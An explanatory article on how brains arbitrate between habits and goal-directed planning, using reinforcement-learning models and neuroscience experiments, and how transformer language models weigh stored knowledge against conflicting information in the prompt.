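# How brains and transformers choose between stored habits and new evidence

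## What are the two sources of a response, and what is arbitration?

Arbitration is whatever determines how much each of two competing sources contributes to a response. Neuroscientists use the word for the brain, where one source is habit, built up by repetition, and the other is a plan worked out from the present situation. A similar competition arises in transformer language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can answer a question from their weights (numbers adjusted during training and fixed during use) or from the text of the prompt. The two sources usually agree, and then nobody can tell from the response alone which one produced it. Researchers therefore study arbitration by creating cases where the sources conflict.

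### Habits, goals and the devaluation test

The standard way of doing this in animals is the devaluation test. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind free, whether or not they pressed. They then taught one group an aversion to the food the lever had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to the account of the early work in Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the lever earned sucrose pellets, and the aversion came from pairing the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. Rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less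 than rats with an aversion to the free food.

The last stage gives no pellets because they would let the rat learn by trial and error that pressing now led to something nasty, and slow down for that reason. Balleine and colleagues saw this happen in one experiment, where an action that had persisted in the unrewarded test soon declined once the spoiled sucrose was delivered. Without deliveries, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever yields pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. Any rat presses less when pellets stop coming, so only the difference from the control group is informative.

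A rat that passes the test is performing a goal-directed action, which it chooses for the expected outcome and changes when that outcome loses its value. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two criteria for such an action: the animal uses its knowledge of what the action leads to, and it wants that outcome when it chooses. A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers and that persists after its outcome has lost its value.

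The same lever press can be habitual or goal-directed. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarises a long series of experiments, begun by Adams, in which devaluation reduced pressing after moderate training but made no difference after overtraining. Food can also be devalued by satiety instead of illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice filled up for 45 minutes on the flavour of liquid food they had been working for, and those with limited training then pressed less than they did after filling up on another flavour. Results in people are less consistent. Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, describe mixed success in getting long practice to produce inflexible behaviour in the laboratory, perhaps because volunteers there keep using deliberate control.

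Persistence alone also doesn't show that a rat is acting from habit. In several of the experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, rats pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sucrose again after falling ill. A rat that keeps pressing may be acting from habit, or it may not yet have learned that the sucrose has lost its value.

### Two ways to learn what an action is worth

Theorists have tried to say what computation might lie behind each kind of behaviour, and most accounts start from prediction error, the difference between what was expected and what happened. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* has an everyday example: a free donut with the morning coffee is a positive error, and getting decaffeinated by mistake is a negative one. If $Q$ is the reward an animal expects from an action and $r$ the reward it gets, the error is

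$$\delta = r - Q.$$

Model-free learning consists of nudging the expectation by a fraction of this error:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,\delta,$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 and a rat expects 0.6 from pressing. The pellet arrives, the error is 0.4, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the expectation rises to 0.64. (Where an action leads on to further choices, the predicted value of the next step stands in for the rewards still to come.) Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, compare the result to a look-up table: one number per action in each situation, with no record of why the number is what it is.

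Model-based learning keeps the reasons. The learner acquires an internal model of what leads to what, and computes the value of an action when it needs one, by weighting each possible outcome $s$ by its probability:

$$Q(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, V(s).$$

If a press brings a pellet nine times in ten, and a pellet is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.9. If the pellets are then made disgusting, so that each is worth −1, the model-based value drops to −0.9 before the rat touches the lever again. The entry in the look-up table stays near 0.9, because it summarises past reward and nothing has happened since to correct it. During the unrewarded test it falls by a tenth of the error at each press, but it falls just as fast in the control group. Purely model-free rats would therefore show no difference between the groups, which is the pattern seen in overtrained rats.

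Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, contrast looking back over past rewards (model-free evaluation) with looking ahead to available futures (model-based evaluation). Model-free evaluation takes little computation but adapts slowly. Model-based evaluation adapts immediately, but Dolan and Dayan point out that the tree of possible futures soon grows too large for attention and working memory to hold.

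"Habit" and "model-free" are different kinds of term, although much of the literature uses them almost as synonyms. Habit is defined by how an animal behaves in a test, whereas model-free learning is defined by a computation that would explain the behaviour if the brain carried it out.

With two values for the same action, something has to combine them. In the model that Kool and colleagues use, the combination is a weighted average:

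$$Q_{\text{net}} = w\,Q_{\text{model-based}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}.$$

For the rat with the spoiled pellets, $w = 1$ gives a value of −0.9, so the rat leaves the lever alone. With $w = 0$ the value is 0.9 and the rat keeps pressing it, and with $w = 0.5$ the two values cancel. In this model, arbitration is whatever sets $w$. One hypothesis is that the brain weighs the greater accuracy of planning against the effort it takes.

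### How a transformer produces a word

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) devised prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. One of them, lightly shortened, is "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?"

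The model first turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions: a head working at the end of the prompt can read from the position of "London" and write what it finds there into the vector at the end. The second is a feed-forward layer (many papers say MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the sum after $L$ layers, which in slightly shortened notation is

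$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are what the attention heads and the feed-forward layer added at layer $k$.

To choose the next token, the model rescales the final sum and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

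For the Poland prompt, the contest comes down to a subtraction. If $z$ stands for a token's score, then

$$\log \frac{p(\text{London})}{p(\text{Warsaw})} = z_{\text{London}} - z_{\text{Warsaw}}.$$

Anything a head or feed-forward layer writes to the stream in favour of one city contributes to this difference, apart from the common rescaling. The standard design has no separate component for arbitration. If some components do arbitrate, they acquired that role during training, and researchers need experiments to find them.

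What a transformer has learned is spread through its weights, although a common shorthand has the feed-forward layers holding the facts and the attention heads fetching the context. The shorthand is partly right. Barez and colleagues describe feed-forward layers as often retrieving factual knowledge, and by the count in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) these layers contain about two-thirds of a model's parameters. But Yu and colleagues cite work in which attention heads extract a stored fact from the position of its subject, here "Poland". Elhage and colleagues also show that a transformer with no layers, only its first and last matrices, can still learn that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack".

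### Stored and contextual knowledge

It is safer to define the two sources by what a model can answer, and to leave open where inside the model the answer comes from. Stored knowledge covers what a model can answer from its weights alone, and contextual knowledge covers what it can answer only with information in the prompt. Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, make nearly the same distinction between what they call parametric and contextual knowledge, and concede in a footnote that "knowledge" may be an anthropomorphic word for what a token predictor has.

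We can tell the two sources apart by deleting the first sentence of the Poland prompt. If the model then answers "Warsaw", it has that fact stored. When the sentence is included, an answer of "London" comes from the context. The full prompt contradicts the stored fact, which researchers call a context-memory conflict.

The deletion check is easy to skip but worth doing. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran it on 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?* and found that some of the smaller ones could not name the author of a single book unprompted. Those models therefore had no memory to override when they repeated a false author from the prompt.

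The right choice for the rat was fairly clear, since pressing for food that disgusts it does it no good. The right answer to the Poland prompt is less clear because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, the model might be meant to recall the real capital or to follow the sentence it has just read. One option is to ask for both answers. Aharoni and colleagues trained a model to give a contextual and a parametric answer side by side. One of their training examples asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania, and supplies a passage in which they had replaced Ukraine with Brazil. The contextual answer is Brazil and the parametric answer is Ukraine. However, someone who wants to know about the actual world still needs a single answer, and choosing it requires a standard for how much a piece of text should count.

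### How far a belief should move

The usual standard is Bayes' rule. Its odds form, for a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$, is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}.$$

The odds of a hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false.

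Suppose the prior odds are a million to one against London being the capital of Poland, and the only new evidence is one unsourced sentence saying that it is. Even if such a sentence is a thousand times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds are still a thousand to one against the claim, so the answer should be Warsaw.

A stored answer should give way more easily when the fact can change. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the football World Cup, which Argentina held from 2022 until it lost the 2026 final to Spain. A model trained before that final has "Argentina" stored, but ought not to be very sure of it once the tournament is over. If its odds on Spain are 1 to 9, a match report that is 100 times more likely if Spain won raises them to 100 to 9, a probability of about 92 per cent. The model should then abandon its stored answer, even though this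 likelihood ratio is a tenth of the one that failed to shift "Warsaw".

The likelihood ratio depends on the source as well as on the words. If a writer would have typed the same sentence whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change. A second copy of a sentence from the same writer adds almost nothing, for much the same reason.

Bayes' rule becomes a sum when written in logarithms, and the contest between "London" and "Warsaw" in the residual stream is also a sum. The resemblance is suggestive but limited, because nothing in the architecture makes a sentence in the prompt shift that sum by as much as its likelihood ratio warrants. The probability of a next word also differs from the probability of a fact. For example, a model continuing a novel in which Poland has moved its capital to London should write "London" without treating it as a fact about the real world.

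By this standard, a model can make two opposite errors. It can fail to make a warranted correction, as when it is given the match report and still answers Argentina, or it can make an unwarranted one, as when an unsupported sentence leads it to answer that London is the capital of Poland. Yu and colleagues and Fouilhé and colleagues both illustrate the problem with a prompt that updates outdated facts and a prompt injection, which is text planted in a model's input to mislead or redirect it. Both errors come in degrees. A model that moves from 10 per cent to 30 when the evidence supports 92 has still missed most of a warranted correction. Relying more or less on the prompt in general reduces one error but increases the other, so to make fewer of both, a model has to distinguish good evidence from bad.

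An update is warranted if the support available at the time justifies it, whether or not the new answer proves true. For example, a model updates well when it adopts a result from a careful newspaper, even if the paper retracts it the next day. Treating an anonymous, unsupported claim as settled is a bad update even if the claim turns out to be right.

Experiments seldom score models this way, and their vocabulary can hide the difference. Aharoni and colleagues call a model robust when it follows the doctored passage, while Fouilhé and colleagues want models to be robust against false information in the prompt. A model that follows a doctored passage and answers that Brazil borders Belarus and Romania is robust in the first sense but not in the second. Neither sense depends on how good the grounds were for trusting the passage.

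## How does the brain choose between a habit and a plan?

The weight $w$ in Kool and colleagues' formula sets how much planning counts relative to stored value, and a theory of arbitration has to explain what determines $w$. The most influential explanation is that the brain gives control to whichever system is likely to be more accurate at the time. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, developed this idea for rats pressing levers, and many later experiments on people start from it.

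### Control by the less uncertain system

In Daw, Niv and Dayan's model, a rat gets food by pressing a lever, which drops the food into a tray called the magazine, and then entering the magazine. Either action at the wrong moment earns nothing. A model-based planning system values a lever press by following the tree of possible states to its end, while a model-free caching system looks up a stored value. Daw, Niv and Dayan place planning in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and caching in the dorsolateral striatum, deep beneath the cortex. They call this strict separation a simplification, since loops connect the two regions.

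Each system holds a spread of possible values for an action, with a probability attached to each. The mean $\mu$ of the spread is the system's estimate, and the variance $\sigma^2$ is its uncertainty. Arbitration is then a single comparison:

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \mu_{\text{plan}} & \text{if } \sigma^2_{\text{plan}} < \sigma^2_{\text{cache}} \\ \mu_{\text{cache}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

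The comparison happens separately for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and the more certain estimate is used even if it is lower. A softmax then turns these values into probabilities of choosing each action, so the rat usually, but not always, takes the action with the highest estimated value.

Uncertainty in this sense means ignorance, not chance. Suppose a lever pays out at random half the time. A system that has learned that the rate is exactly 50 per cent can't predict whether the next press will pay out, but it has no uncertainty about the average value of pressing.

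Both systems start with equally little information, but planning improves faster because it uses more of the information in each experience. A cache values an action partly by the stored value of the next step, so the effect of a reward moves back one step at a time. In a simple cache with all values starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first pellet raises the value of entering the magazine to 0.1. The value of pressing the lever stays at 0 because entering the magazine still had a value of 0 at the time of the press. It rises to 0.01 on the second trial. A planner can use the first pellet immediately, since that one trial links pressing to food in the magazine and entering the magazine to eating.

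With long training the cache becomes about as certain as the planner. Neither system's uncertainty falls to zero, because both allow for the possibility that the task has changed and gradually stop counting old trials. A realistic tree has too many branches to search in full, and shortcuts reduce accuracy, so Daw, Niv and Dayan assume that each step of the search adds some "computational noise" to the planner's uncertainty. Looking up a stored number adds hardly any. Because of this assumption, the cache eventually becomes the more certain system for the lever press, which is two steps from the food, and the rat presses out of habit.

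The model reproduces the basic devaluation result, in which moderately trained rats press less for spoiled food and overtrained rats keep pressing. That result is easy to reproduce, so the exceptions are a better test. When rats learn two actions for two different foods, they stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. In the model, this is because their experience is spread over more states and actions, and since old trials fade, the cache never has enough data on any one of them. Entering the magazine also stays sensitive after overtraining, which the model explains by its being only one step from the food, so that planning it involves less noise. The evidence for this second exception is weaker. Daw, Niv and Dayan found few reports of it besides the experiment they cite, in which the effect was significant only when the control rats were pooled with two groups of rats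 with brain lesions.

Lesions also suggest that the two systems run side by side. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum learn the task almost normally, but they never lose their sensitivity to devaluation, however long they train. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, leaves even moderately trained rats insensitive. *Hierarchical Action Control* cautions that a rat with prelimbic damage may fail the devaluation test because it retrieves what it learned less accurately or can't translate it into action, not because a habit has taken over. The striatal result is less ambiguous, because a rat that adjusts to the new value must have some working knowledge of the outcome. Inactivating a third region, the infralimbic cortex, in overtrained rats brings goal-directed behaviour back, so the plan must have survived the training. Daw, Niv and Dayan mention this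 region as a candidate for the arbitrator.

Their theory also offers a new explanation for the rats that pressed less only after tasting the spoiled sucrose again. The usual explanation is that these rats had not yet learned that the sucrose was now nasty. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest that the planner had already registered the change, and that the taste made its estimate more certain, which shifted control away from the cache. If the taste matters only because it shifts control this way, rats with a disabled caching system should stop pressing without tasting the sucrose again, whereas the usual explanation predicts that they would still need the taste.

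The weakest point of the account is the computational noise, which is assumed rather than measured. Without it, the planner would keep control of lever pressing too, and the habit would never form. The model also explains the direction of each effect but does not try to fit its size.

### Reliability from recent mistakes

Tracking whole probability distributions takes a lot of work, and arbitration is partly supposed to save work. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) point out in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* that arbitration must take little effort, or it uses up whatever the brain saves by not planning. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, proposed measuring how wrong each system has recently been, which takes less work.

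The model starts with the errors themselves. A planner predicts which state comes next, so its mistakes are state prediction errors. Ding, in a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), writes the error and the correction that follows it as

$$\delta_{\text{state}} = 1 - T(s,a,s'), \qquad T(s,a,s') \leftarrow T(s,a,s') + \eta\,\delta_{\text{state}},$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability the planner gave to landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Suppose someone in a maze gives a probability of 0.7 to reaching the blue room by turning left, and does reach it. The error is 0.3, and with $\eta = 0.2$ the probability rises to 0.76, while those of the other rooms shrink to keep the total at 1. Landing in a room with a probability of 0.3 would have produced an error of 0.7. The cache's mistakes are the reward prediction errors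 of the previous section.

Next, the model converts each run of errors into an estimate of uncertainty, and reliability is roughly the inverse. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, which applies the model to obsessive-compulsive disorder, describes the two conversions. For the planner, the model uses Bayesian inference to estimate how uncertain its predictions are, given its history of state prediction errors. For the cache it uses a simpler rule, from Pearce and Hall's theory of animal learning, which amounts to a running average of the size of the reward errors:

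$$\Omega \leftarrow \Omega + \eta\,(|\delta| - \Omega).$$

The average ignores the sign of each error because positive and negative errors would otherwise cancel out. A cached value that is 0.5 too high on one trial and 0.5 too low on the next would have an average error of zero, despite being wrong by 0.5 both times.

The reliabilities don't set the weight directly. They set two transition rates, which move control between the systems a little at a time. If $P$ is the probability that planning is in control, a simple version of the update is

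$$P \leftarrow P + k_{\text{in}}(1-P) - k_{\text{out}}P.$$

The rate into planning, $k_{\text{in}}$, rises when the cache has been unreliable, and the rate out of planning, $k_{\text{out}}$, rises when the planner has been unreliable. If the probability of planning starts at $P = 0.5$, with $k_{\text{in}} = 0.3$ and $k_{\text{out}} = 0.1$, it becomes 0.6 after one trial. If the rates stay the same, it settles at $k_{\text{in}} / (k_{\text{in}} + k_{\text{out}}) = 0.75$. So one surprising trial changes the balance only partly, and in a stable environment people should settle into a steady mixture of habit and planning, as Kim and colleagues note.

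Finally, $P$ takes the place of $w$ in the weighted average of planned and cached values.

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty's measure takes little computation, but it gives the planner a lower rating for randomness that no one could have predicted. If an action leads to one room 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, a planner that has learned these odds perfectly still has an average state prediction error of $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. At 50:50 the average is 0.5. By Daw, Niv and Dayan's definition, in contrast, a planner that has the odds right isn't uncertain at all. The lower rating may make some sense, since a plan that reaches its target half the time is less useful, even though the planner has the odds right.

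Any running score of errors also can't reflect a change until the change has produced an error. A well-trained cache has been predicting pellets almost perfectly, so its reliability score is at its highest when an experimenter spoils the pellets.

### One choice worked by hand

Suppose the planner values going left at 0.2 and going right at 0.6, while the cache, going by past rewards, has left at 0.9 and right at 0.1. With a weight of 0.7 on planning,

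$$\begin{aligned} Q(\text{left}) &= 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.41, \\ Q(\text{right}) &= 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45, \end{aligned}$$

and right comes out ahead. With a weight of 0.5,

$$\begin{aligned} Q(\text{left}) &= 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.55, \\ Q(\text{right}) &= 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.35, \end{aligned}$$

and left wins. Nothing about the two options has changed between the calculations, only how far each system counts.

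The tipping point is a weight of two-thirds. The cache favours left by 0.8 and the planner favours right by only 0.4, so planning needs twice the cache's weight to prevail. At a weight of 0.6, planning has the larger share of control and still loses. Under Daw, Niv and Dayan's rule it would have won, provided it was the more certain system for both actions, because the cached values would then have dropped out altogether. (They do mention a certainty-weighted average as an alternative.)

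A higher value also makes an option more likely to be chosen, but not certain. If the choice follows a softmax with a sharpness of 5, the 0.04 advantage in the first case gives a 55 per cent chance of going right, and the 0.2 advantage in the second gives a 73 per cent chance of going left.

### Looking for the arbitrator in a scanner

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty tested their model on volunteers in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. According to Caltech's account, the volunteers first explored a series of on-screen rooms, then moved through them by choosing left or right twice, keeping only the coins in the last room. In each round they learned which colour of coin they could exchange for money, so someone planning ahead could switch immediately, while someone relying on cached values would still favour the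 previous round's colour. In some rounds every colour counted, which made the task more habitual. The researchers also varied the odds of getting from one room to another.

Among the models compared, the one that best matched the choices and the brain data gave more control to the more reliable system. The inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, which is at the very front of the brain, appeared to weigh the two systems against each other. One signal that researchers look for in such regions is the reliability of whichever system is more reliable on a given trial, which *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* calls "max reliability". That later study, which scanned 28 people, also located the prediction errors that the model uses to calculate each system's reliability. State prediction errors went with activity in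 the insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and reward prediction errors with activity in the ventral striatum.

In Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty's data, the coupling between the prefrontal regions and the posterior putamen, a part of the striatum linked to habit, changed with which system was more reliable. They found no such change in coupling with the areas involved in planning. Dolan and Dayan describe an earlier experiment in which activity in the right posterior putamen grew as people trained until they ignored devaluation. O'Doherty suggested that habit may be the default and that the arbitrator suppresses it when planning is likely to work better, but offered this as an idea for future work.

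Kim and colleagues then made the planning harder. Twenty-four adults, 22 of them in the scanner, made two choices in a row to win silver, red or blue tokens whose cash value changed from trial to trial. The second choice offered either two options or four, and the odds of moving from one state to another were either 90:10 or 50:50. People mostly planned more when they had four options, and fell back on cached values only when the transitions were also unpredictable. Kim and colleagues had expected four options to overwhelm the planner and push people back onto cached values. The increase in planning fits the behaviour of the rats with two actions and two foods, which also stayed goal-directed in the more complex task. The reliability signals in the inferior prefrontal cortex also varied with complexity.

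Kim and colleagues scored how often people made the choice an ideal planner would have made. In simulations, a planner scored higher than a cache in every condition. But someone who keeps planning and does it badly will also score low, so a drop in the hardest condition isn't enough to show that the cache took over. The case for that switch also depends on the fitted models.

Imaging can't show whether these prefrontal regions arbitrate. A region whose activity tracks reliability might set the weights, but it might equally receive the result from elsewhere or track something that often accompanies reliability, such as confidence. The reliability values come from the researchers' model, and another model could produce values that correlate with them. Labels such as "habit area" are also less certain than they sound. In their 2011 experiment, Daw and colleagues expected a purely model-free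 signal in the ventral striatum but found one that mixed both systems' predictions, in about the proportions that best explained people's choices.

### Changing the balance by stimulation

Researchers have to interfere with a brain region to show that it matters. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) used magnetic pulses that dampen activity in a patch of cortex for at least 20 minutes. Each of their 25 volunteers came in three times, once each for stimulation of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the left, and the top of the head as a control.

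The volunteers then played a two-step game. They first chose between two pictures, each of which led to its usual pair of further pictures 70 per cent of the time and to the other pair otherwise. They then chose within that pair and either earned a reward or didn't. The informative trials are those where a rare transition, to the less likely pair, ends in a reward. A model-free learner repeats the first choice because a reward followed it, while a planner tends to switch because the other picture is more likely to lead back to the pair where the reward was found.

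People behaved like a mixture of the two learners after all three kinds of stimulation. Stimulating the right side reduced the planning component compared with the control site ($p = 0.01$) but did not significantly change the model-free component. Stimulating the left side had no overall effect, although people with poor working memory planned relatively less after it than people with good working memory. The direct comparison of right with left was not significant ($p = 0.13$), so the experiment doesn't establish that the right side matters more.

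This result is causal evidence, but not necessarily about arbitration. Smittenaar and colleagues suggest that the pulses disrupted some component of planning, which made its predictions less certain and so reduced its influence. If so, the arbitrator itself was working properly. *Transcranial direct current stimulation of right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (2014) reports a failed attempt to produce the opposite effect by passing a weak current through the same region.

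In *Neurostimulation reveals context-dependent arbitration between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, Weissengruber, Lee and colleagues (2019) instead stimulated the supposed arbitrator, a part of the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex where earlier imaging had found signals for the reliability of both systems. Excitatory and inhibitory currents there shifted the balance between planning and model-free control in opposite directions. The currents also changed how often people switched from one dominant system to the other, and both effects depended on whether the task at that moment favoured planning or model-free control. This is better evidence for arbitration than the magnetic study, because damage to the planner alone would not obviously produce this combination of effects. But currents applied through the scalp spread, so the effects may not come from the target region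 alone.

It is also hard to tell a damaged system from a damaged arbitrator in animals. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (2025) describes monkeys that could learn either which picture or which action was rewarded. Monkeys with lesions of the ventral striatum favoured learning about actions and responded faster. In the study's model, changing one parameter can account for this preference without any fault in the arbitration. Gao, Tadayon-Nejad and Cockburn raise the same question about people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who show less planning in such tasks. The planner may be impaired, or the arbitrator may be giving a sound planner too little weight.

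### More than two systems

The reliability account can apply to more than two systems. O'Doherty, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts*, propose that the brain runs many systems at once and weights each by how reliable its predictions have been. They argue that the mechanism also favours simpler systems over ones that take more cognitive effort. They think a single mechanism may serve many kinds of learning, because similar results turn up when people learn from others.

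The name comes from a design for artificial neural networks. As *Anatomical and functional plasticity in early blind individuals* explains, several expert networks compete to learn a task, and a gating network assigns each a weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the experts' outputs. The gating network learns from how well each expert did on each kind of input, so an expert can have a large weight for one problem and almost none for another. This is more selective than a single running score, which a system carries from one situation to the next regardless of where it earned that score.

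Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, tested the idea using a model with four experts. In the task, 33 volunteers learned which fruit each Pac-Man-like character preferred. The characters differed in colour, stripe orientation and mouth direction, but only two of these features mattered in any one block of trials. One expert tracked all eight combinations of features. The other three each tracked a single pair of features, so they had only four combinations each to learn, but two of them tracked the wrong pair. The model gave more weight to experts with smaller recent prediction errors.

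When Cortese and colleagues fitted the model to the volunteers' choices, the expert with the right pair got the most weight. Faster learners also favoured the best expert more strongly. But Cortese and colleagues caution that the brain may not carry out this computation. In many cases, a model with only one expert described a person's choices more simply than the whole mixture did.

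## What do effort, time pressure and repetition change, and are there really two systems?

A plan can be more reliable than a habit and still not be worth making. Someone choosing between two similar routes home might spend more time working out which is quicker than the quicker one saves. Reliability models mostly leave out the time and effort of planning, and Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty's version has only a constant bias in favour of the cache. Other accounts start from that time and effort, or from how often someone has already performed an action. Some of the evidence for these accounts also casts doubt on whether there are two separate systems.

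### When planning pays for itself

In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray treat thinking time as lost income. Under their rule, an animal should work out the value of an action $a$ by planning only if

$$\text{VPI}(a) > \bar{R}\,\tau.$$

Here $\tau$ is the time planning takes and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward the animal collects per unit of time, so the right-hand side is the reward it gives up by stopping to think. VPI, the value of perfect information, is the extra reward the animal can expect from knowing exactly what the action is worth.

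Information is worth something only if it changes the choice. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the cache's estimates for the best and second-best actions, and $q$ the true value of $a$. The gain from learning $q$ is then

$$\text{gain}(q) = \begin{cases} \mu_2 - q & \text{if } a \text{ looked best and } q < \mu_2 \\ q - \mu_1 & \text{if } a \text{ did not look best and } q > \mu_1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

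and VPI is the average gain over all the values of $q$ that the cache treats as possible.

Suppose the cached value of going left is 0.6 and that of going right is 0.5, but the true value of going left is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. If it is 0.3, an animal that finds this out by planning can go right instead and gain 0.2. If it is 0.9, planning gains nothing, because the animal would have gone left anyway. The VPI is the average of these two gains, 0.1. If planning takes a second, it is worthwhile when the animal earns 0.05 a second, but not when it earns 0.2. Practice also favours habit. Once it has narrowed the possible values of going left to 0.55 and 0.65, left is the better choice either way, so planning gains nothing.

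In simulations, deliberation stopped after about 100 trials of lever pressing, so spoiling the food after 40 trials changed behaviour at once, but spoiling it after 240 did not. Real rats often pause at a fork in a maze and turn their heads towards each option. They do this less after long training, as the model would predict.

Keramati's model also differs from Daw, Niv and Dayan's on why rats with two levers and two foods stay goal-directed. In Keramati's model, the two foods are about equally good, so the cached values never reliably show which lever is better. If one food were much better, his model predicts that the rats would form a habit after all, whereas in Daw, Niv and Dayan's model the relative value of the foods makes no difference.

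A weakness of the rule is that it computes VPI entirely from cached values. When someone hears that a reward has become worthless, their cached values are as certain as before, so the rule gives them no reason to plan.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, propose a simpler comparison. The brain keeps track of how much reward each system earns in a given task, subtracts a cost $c$ for planning, and plans if

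$$\bar{r}_{\text{plan}} - c > \bar{r}_{\text{cache}}.$$

Planning doesn't increase winnings in the two-step game, so raising the stakes there would give people little reason to plan more. Simulated planners earned no more than simulated model-free learners, and among 197 people the amount of planning had no reliable relation to winnings ($r = 0.10$). Kool and colleagues therefore built a new version in which each trial begins in one of two starting states. Both states offer a guaranteed route to each of the same two destinations, where the points available drift over time. A planner who finds a good destination from one starting state will also choose it from the other, but a model-free learner won't. People who planned more in this version did earn more ($r = 0.55$, with 184 people).

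Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, then multiplied the rewards by five on randomly chosen trials and told people at the start of those trials. People planned more on high-stakes trials in the new game but not in the original, as the comparison predicts. If planning earns an extra half point but the effort is equivalent to losing one point, it isn't worthwhile at normal stakes. At five times the stakes, it earns an extra 2.5 points, which outweighs the effort. If planning earns nothing extra, multiplying the rewards by five doesn't change that. Reliability models don't predict the effect, because larger rewards don't make either system's predictions more accurate.

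Planning also seems to need working memory. When people had to hold two numbers in mind during the two-step game, their choices showed almost no planning. They may simply have been unable to plan with their memory full, so this result alone doesn't show that they weighed whether planning was worth the effort. The stakes experiment is better evidence of that, because people who were able to plan did so more when the stakes were higher.

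Working out whether planning is worthwhile also takes effort, which creates a risk of infinite regress. Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain learns which system to use in a task from past rewards and the effort each system required, much as a model-free learner learns which action to take. If they are right, the choice between habit and planning is partly habitual.

### Responding before the plan is ready

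Under time pressure, people can respond from habit before they have weighed new evidence. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues (2019) in which people learned to press one of four keys for each of four stimuli. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. Both groups then had to learn a new version with two of the responses swapped. When they had to respond very quickly, the heavily trained group made the old response by mistake more often than the other group. When they had more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the groups didn't differ.

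So people who looked fully goal-directed when they had time still had the habit. A test without time pressure can miss a habit that people prepare and then override.

Oh and Collins found a similar effect without such a tight deadline. Their volunteers moved an avatar through a small maze for 200 or 600 trials, then learned a second context in which two of the keys had swapped. In the final test the two contexts alternated at random, and people could correct themselves within a three-second response period. Longer training shifted errors towards the heavily practised keys, mainly between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds into that period. By two or three seconds, the difference between the groups had largely disappeared. The effect was reliable only when the task included features designed to make people relax their deliberate control.

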